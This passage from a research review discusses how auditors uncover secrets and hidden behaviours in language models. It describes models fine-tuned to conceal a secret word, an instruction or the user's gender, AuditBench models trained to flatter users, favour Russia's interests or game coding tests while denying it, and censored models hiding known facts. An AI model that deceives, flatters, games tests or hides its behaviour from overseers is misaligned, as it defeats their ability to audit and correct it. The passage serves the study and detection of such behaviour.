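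*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, added two kinds of secret. One model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but would not reveal it. Another had learned to assume its user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and to deny knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret.

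When the secret-word models gave hints, the auditor guessed the word correctly 42% of the time from the reply alone and about 85% of the time with the best internal readings. With the same readings from the original Gemma, which had no secret, it was correct only 9% to 30% of the time, so the useful information came from what the fine-tuned models had learned. However, the auditor was a small model that saw only one reply at a time, and the earlier study suggests that a stronger auditor with more hints might not have needed internal readings.

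The results changed when the prompts pressed the models to reveal their secrets, which they usually refused to do:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The reply and the best internal reading | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Also a reply whose opening the auditor had supplied | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Also text the model wrote in the user's role | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

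The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where they are closeness scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses. Guessing the gender at random would score 50. Internal readings helped in every column but never beat the best text-only method. They would also be less useful in practice than the scores suggest, because a different reading was best for each secret, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer could not tell which to trust.

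Almost no method recovered the secret word under direct questioning. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret, so in many replies the word is not active anywhere in the internal state. Examining that state during a refusal can therefore miss something the model has learned well. To find it, an auditor needs a prompt that makes the model use the secret, such as a request for a hint.

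The text methods failed on the word for another reason. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the token for the English word, and the success rate rose when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Training had blocked the English word more thoroughly than it had hidden the secret itself.

The internal tools looked much better in an earlier draft of the study. The researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to the secret, which left traces of the secret throughout the models' activations. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. The original set of 20 models was also trained only on the game, so the results from reading their internals may be inflated for the same reason.

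*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) and *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) both still use sets of 20 secret-word models to test newer tools that describe a model's activations in ordinary language.

### Audits in 2026

Real audits rarely begin with a question as precise as what a model's secret word is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to admit to these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as investigator and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour after each investigation.

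Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text outside the chat format. The next two tools also worked only with text, and reached 53% and 52%. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model. Steering the model's internal state toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22%, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have.

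Five of the internal tools together raised the investigator's average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Some of these models were sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but two of the text-based tools revealed it in 15. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the internal tools made results slightly worse on average.

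Some of these failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features for the format of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used this evidence.

All of these secrets were artificial, but in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. Over ten replies per question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%.

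The new training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the model. Recovering them is much stronger evidence of suppression than a refusal. The result resembles the one from image models, where an erased object returned when researchers found another way to request it. In the language-model study, however, the researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so 73% may be too high for the most heavily censored subjects.

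Asking the models also worked well for detecting false answers. The researchers showed each censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The models' judgements were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model. Compared with asking, probes on the internal state did worse for Qwen3-32B and about equally well for the smaller Qwen model, though they took less compute. Most sparse autoencoder features only reflected words already in the text. However, when the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had contained falsehoods, it answered yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

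*Pando* (2026) offers a reason why tools that inspect a model's internals often do no better than questioning the model. If a model describes its own behaviour accurately, a questioner can get the same information without looking inside, and an internal tool may seem useful only because nobody questioned the model well. *Pando* therefore compares models that explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. Questioning matched or beat every internal method when the explanations were truthful. When they were misleading or missing, some internal methods helped, particularly those that trace a decision to the parts of the input that influenced it.
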